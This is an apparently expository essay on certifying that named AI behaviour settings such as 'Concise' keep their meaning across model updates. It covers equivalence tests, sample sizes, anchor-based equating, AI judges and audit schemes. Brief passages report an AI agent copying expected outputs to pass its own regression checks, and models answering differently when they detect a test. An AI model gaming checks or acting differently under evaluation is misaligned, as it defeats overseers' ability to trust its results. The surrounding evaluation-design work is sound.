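An ordinary significance test, like the permutation test described earlier, starts by assuming that the two versions are the same. Suppose the provider tries only 20 prompts and the new replies are 16 percent longer on average. If the changes in log length have a standard deviation of 0.4, the p-value is about 0.11, so the provider could truthfully report no significant difference. But the data are also compatible with replies that are 36 percent longer. Testing fewer prompts makes it easier to report no significant difference.

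Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a survey of one psychology journal that found this mistake in about 38 percent of articles with nonsignificant results. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one.

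An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the provider by starting from the assumption that the setting has changed too much. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The first test assumes that the new replies are shorter than the tolerance allows, and the second that they are longer. With n prompts, the two statistics are

t₁ = (average change + 0.095) / (standard deviation / √n)

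t₂ = (average change − 0.095) / (standard deviation / √n)

The setting passes at the 5 percent level if t₁ is above about 1.65 and t₂ is below about −1.65. A setting whose true change is outside the tolerance then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Equivalently, the setting passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the average change lies entirely within the tolerance.

Suppose the provider runs 151 prompts and the average change is 0.03, or about 3 percent longer. Then t₁ is 3.8 and t₂ is −2.0, so the setting passes. The confidence interval runs from about 2 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. If the average change were 5 percent, the interval would extend to 11 percent longer and the setting would fail. The best estimate would still be well within the tolerance, but the provider couldn't rule out a change outside it.

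A change can also be statistically significant yet small enough to pass. If a test on 2,000 prompts found that replies had become 2 percent longer, the provider could be confident that the increase was real and within the promised limit.

### Choosing the tolerance

How much a pass means depends on the tolerance, which statistics can't determine. Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing it by considering the consequences of acting on the result and any standard range in the field. For generic drugs, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the new drug and the original has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Under that rule, a "concise" setting could still pass if its replies became almost a quarter longer.

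Other fields use both tighter and looser tolerances. *Clinical Evaluation of the Measurement Performance of the Philips Health Watch* used paired measurements and logarithms, as in the example here, and set a margin of 10 percent for resting heart rate and 15 percent for energy expenditure. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* reports that four versions of a psychological test were equivalent in response time, with a tolerance of 0.6 standard deviations. In the "concise" example, that tolerance would let replies grow by 27 percent.

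*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows how to justify a threshold for equivalence. It counted models as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 5 percentage points, because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for thresholds of 3 and 7 points, so readers could see whether the choice affected the findings.

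The best guide for a named setting is probably what users notice or depend on. The provider could show people pairs of replies of different lengths and find the length at which most people call the longer one too long for "concise". A developer whose replies must fit in a box on a screen already knows the limit.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical basis for a tolerance can use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. That is reasonable for a psychologist with limited money, but a provider shouldn't set a label's tolerance this way, because the less it tested, the looser its promise would become.

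### How many prompts?

The provider also wants a setting that hasn't changed to pass. The chance of this is the test's power. Lakens gives a formula that, for paired prompts and no true difference, becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × standard deviation² / tolerance²

The first number corresponds to the 5 percent level and the second to 80 percent power. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.0953, n is 8.56 × 0.16 / 0.00908, or about 151 prompts.

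Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Testing more traits also raises it, because an unchanged setting that must pass on every trait has more chances to fail. With five unrelated traits and 80 percent power for each, it would pass all five only 33 percent of the time. The provider doesn't need a stricter threshold for each trait, because a trait outside its tolerance still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The table shows how many prompts would give an unchanged setting an 80 percent chance of passing on every trait, if the traits are unrelated and equally variable.

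| Tolerance | One trait | Five traits | Ten traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 65 | 75 |
| 10% | 151 | 237 | 273 |
| 5% | 576 | 902 | 1,041 |
| 2% | 3,495 | 5,473 | 6,315 |

These prompt counts are minimums, because few updates leave a setting exactly the same. If replies had become 5 percent longer, showing that the change was under 10 percent would take about 460 prompts instead of 151. If the provider promises that "concise" replies will keep a fixed ratio to the default length, it also has to measure the default's change and subtract it, which adds noise. If the default's changes are as variable as those of "concise" and unrelated to them, the number of prompts doubles from 151 to 302.

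A computer can cheaply count the words in thousands of replies. Warmth is harder to measure because the provider may need people to rate the replies. With 1,041 prompts, that would mean at least 2,082 ratings for each trait.

When answers are scored right or wrong, the number of test problems needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. That is too few, because the formula ignores that an unchanged model can fail the test in either direction, and it gives only about 60 percent power. Lakens's formula gives about 3,780 problems.

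### Deciding and publishing

If the setting passes, the provider can release it under the old label. If the results show that it is outside the tolerance, the provider can retune it or announce that the label's meaning has changed. If the confidence interval extends beyond the tolerance on one side, the result is usually inconclusive, and the provider may want to add prompts. It has to plan for this in advance, because adding prompts until a setting passes will lead it to approve too many settings that are outside the tolerance.

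Providers rarely publish enough for anyone to check such a decision. Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a numerical tolerance in advance or released the individual results for the tasks in question. Singh asks developers to state the tolerance, run the equivalence test, report how many answers changed as well as the net difference, compare the sample size with the size required, and release the individual results. The same information would let outsiders check a claim that "Concise" had kept its meaning after a model update.

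### Changing the prompts without changing the scale

A fixed set of test prompts goes out of date because people start asking about new things and old prompts may leak into training data. But if testers replace the prompts, longer replies might come from harder questions rather than a change in the setting.

Exam boards face the same problem. They need new questions every year, but a score of 600 should represent the same ability each time. In a method called test equating, they repeat some old questions, known as anchor items. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder, and the board can adjust the scores.

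*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes using anchors to compare AI models over time. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, replaced the tests in its public ranking, so scores from the first and second versions can't be compared. Part of one group of tests, Big Bench, appeared in both versions and could have linked the two sets of scores.

Anchors can also be test-takers shared between tests. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same models answer every group of questions, which puts all the questions on one scale. A provider could do the same for a label by running a frozen open-weight model on both the old and new prompts. Suppose that model's "concise" replies average 150 words on the old prompts and 165 on the new ones. This suggests that the new prompts lead to replies about 10 percent longer, so if the product's "concise" replies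 also went from 150 words to 165, the label would probably have kept its meaning. This would work even if the provider had retired the original version and couldn't run it on the new prompts.

Quirks in the frozen model can distort the adjustment. If that model writes unusually long replies to medical questions, a new set with more of them will make the correction too large. Using several frozen models would show whether they agree. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) offers a related safeguard for choosing questions that don't favor one family of models. It never uses a company's own models to select the questions on which it scores that company.

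### Does the measure work the same way on both versions?

Equating assumes that the test measures the same thing each time. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. A questionnaire has it if two people with the same level of a trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, uses this definition:

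F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, y is its level and g is the group. The distribution of scores, F, depends only on the trait. For a label, the groups are the old and new versions of the model. Two equally warm replies should get the same warmth score, on average, whichever version wrote them.

Word counts can fail this test because, if the new version puts its "concise" answers into dense tables, they may have fewer words but take longer to read. Counting emoji would be a poor measure of friendliness if the old version showed warmth with emoji and the new one with kind phrasing.

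The worst measure would probably be a personality questionnaire given to the model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. They attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to a tendency to choose one end of the scale or a particular option, whatever the question. Among people, the figure was 9 to 16 percent. *GYROval* (2026) describes one result of this bias. Models that agreed more with statements expressing a trait also agreed more with statements expressing its opposite, whereas people who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models also shift toward socially desirable answers when they can tell they are taking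 a test. A model's score could therefore change because its answering habits changed, even if its replies to users stayed the same.

The provider can check an automatic measure by having people rate a sample of replies without knowing which version wrote them. If people find a group of replies from each version equally warm but the automatic score is higher for the new version's replies, the measure isn't invariant.

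Researchers disagree about how much invariance to require. According to *GYROval*, some consider full invariance too demanding for comparing countries, while others have shown that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. A weaker form would be enough for some labels. Suppose a warmth score is half a point too high for everything the new version writes. Comparing the old and new "Friendly" scores would then be misleading, but subtracting the default's score from Friendly's within each version cancels the error. A promise about how much warmer Friendly is than the default is therefore easier to test than a promise about its absolute warmth.

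### AI judges that change

Providers often use another model to score qualities such as warmth, since human raters are slow and expensive, but that model may be updated too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The average score shifted in all five pairs. The largest shift was a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6.

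Checking how well a judge agrees with people may not reveal such a shift. The two Sonnet versions correlated almost equally with the human scores (0.51 and 0.53), because correlation reflects which essays score higher than others, not how harsh the grading is. Averaging several answers from a judge doesn't help either, since every answer has the same bias.

The simplest remedy is to save the old replies and have one judge score both old and new. Suppose last year's judge gave the old "Friendly" replies 7.0 out of 10 and this year's judge gives the new ones 6.4. If this year's judge also gives the old replies 6.4, the preset probably hasn't changed. Using an open-weight judge that the provider runs itself would also avoid unexpected updates to the judge.

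A provider that needs scores to stay comparable for years can also equate the judge. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to recalibrate each version. On average, this removed almost all of the false 133-point drop, although a single recalibration was typically off by about 7 points. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Applying the same correction to every score may still be too simple, because on some essay sets the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones.

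### Passing the test but breaking the promise

A public set of prompts lets outsiders repeat the test, but a developer can train on it, and the "Concise" setting might then keep its usual response length only on those prompts. A private set prevents this but requires people to trust whoever keeps it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules for choosing prompts along with some examples, keep the current set private, and release each set once a new one replaces it.

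Developers can tune to a private test without training on it. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a preset's prompt text, each of which changes the effect by slightly more than the tolerance. If it tests each one on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The company should therefore test only its final choice on the prompts it kept out of the tuning. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), which describes lasting behavioral contracts for AI agents that revise their own skills, similarly warns that a system repairing a failed update may copy the expected outputs if it can see them.

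A strict contract can also preserve old mistakes, just as a pinned label can. In *Self-Regression-Test*, the checks blocked 31 percent of correct fixes, but only 8 percent once the system could retire outdated checks. People who want labels to follow the best current behavior would have good reason to object to a certificate with no way to retire outdated checks.

Most tests use single questions, but a style can drift over a long conversation, as Ding and colleagues found. The provider could replay saved conversations and compare the old and new versions' next replies. However, the old version's replies in those conversations may pull the new version toward the old style and hide a change. Conversations with a simulated user avoid this but are harder to compare. In either case, a hundred messages from one conversation provide much less evidence than a hundred separate conversations, since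 they share the same history. For agents, *Self-Regression-Test* resets the environment for each test, so it misses irreversible actions and problems that carry over from one call to the next.

Averages can hide opposite changes. If "concise" replies about cooking became 20 percent longer and those about medicine became 17 percent shorter, the average change in the logarithm of length would be about zero. Testing each subject separately, as Ma and colleagues recommend, would take at least 604 prompts for four subjects instead of 151, and the provider has to think of the right groups beforehand. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), the developer declares before training which cases the update should change, then tests how often decisions change everywhere else. In the paper's experiments, an edit could look limited on average while completely changing behavior in one group of cases. A provider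 could use the same method to announce that medical replies will get longer and certify that the others won't.

The spread of replies can also change. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent over five checks while the variety of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. Replies under "friendly" could likewise stay as warm on average but all open with the same greeting. A contract can cover this with a separate promise, such as a limit on how many "concise" replies exceed 250 words.

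Comparing every release with the original definition keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed, and it can keep a recovery from being mistaken for a new fault. *ContractBench* (2026) reports that the ability to follow exact requirements fell and then recovered across successive GPT-5 models. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would have seen the recovery as another large change, even though it brought the behavior back toward the original.

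### Who should run the test?

A provider can test its own settings and publish the result. This is cheap, and it lets the provider test a new version before release, including presets that exist only in its app. But users have to trust its choice of prompts, measures and tolerance. Publishing the individual results would help, and outsiders could also score how open each provider is. Abraham and Bucknall do something similar for updates in general. Their scorecard includes whether customers can pin an exact version, whether the changelog describes changes in behavior or only new models, and whether developers receive notice.

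A public conformance test lets anyone check a service against a published standard. Moonshot created one for companies that host its open-weight Kimi models, after users reported that some hosts' versions performed worse than Moonshot's own. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks. The first confirms that the host enforces the correct settings, and the others cover reading text in images, understanding images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot plans to keep a public ranking of the hosts and gives them early access to new models so they can fix problems before release.

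The tool-call check is the closest existing precedent for testing a label. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check sends a fixed set of 2,000 prompts to the host and compares the model's decisions to call a tool with those from Moonshot's own service. EvalScope gives a similarity score of 0.73 as the rough threshold for passing. A test for "Concise" could use the same design, with the old version as the reference instead of Moonshot's service. The existing check only tests whether two companies run the same model alike, so it doesn't show whether a new model preserves what an old setting did.

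An outside auditor could keep the test prompts private and inspect things the public can't see, such as a preset's prompt text or the rules for routing requests to different models. An outside audit would cost the most, and an auditor may hesitate to fail a company that pays its fee.

| Who tests | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Cheap, and possible before release | Users have to trust its choices |
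| Anyone, with a public test | Outsiders can repeat it | Developers can tune to it |
| An outside auditor | Private prompts and inside access | Expensive, and the auditor may depend on the client |

The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a style such as "Quirky", a provider's own published test is probably enough. A setting such as "Allow low-risk actions" can do real damage if its meaning shifts, so an outside audit would be easier to justify. Continuous monitoring of the kind Leshin and colleagues built could help with both by showing when a setting needs another test between releases.

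### What existing schemes certify

None of the standards or certificates described here covers whether a named setting keeps its meaning across updates, and no other scheme appears to.

The closest certificate is for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards organization BSI, says that certification combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent fail. It covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and risks to society. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. An agent could pass all these tests even if replies under its "Concise" setting doubled in length, because the added length would not make them harmful.

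International standards mostly apply to organizations and methods. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI systems, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a companion standard for the bodies that certify those companies. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* summarizes another document, an overview of how to test AI systems. A company could use these standards to organize its testing of labels, but it would have to decide for itself what to promise for each label and how much deviation to allow.

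*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, with several levels of assurance and continuing checks instead of a single inspection. The audits would cover safety and security practices, so they would not normally cover a change in a chatbot's tone. The paper also considers the risks of having companies pay their own auditors, which would apply equally to audits of the labels on behavior settings.

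AIUC has proposed much of the documentation that a certificate for named settings would need. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an AI system, including a new model version, a different system prompt and a change in routing. Each can alter a named setting. AIUC recommends reassessing only what the change affects, provided the bank can show that the rest is untouched. It also suggests recording the exact configuration, the date and scope of testing, any open problems and the events that require a new test.

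A certificate for "Concise" could use the same record and add the behavior promised under that label, the measures, the tolerance and the reference version. The provider would have to commit to these limits before it knew how the new version performed, as medical device makers do under the FDA's change plans. The certificate would lapse when the provider changed the model, the preset's text or the routing, unless the new version passed the same test.
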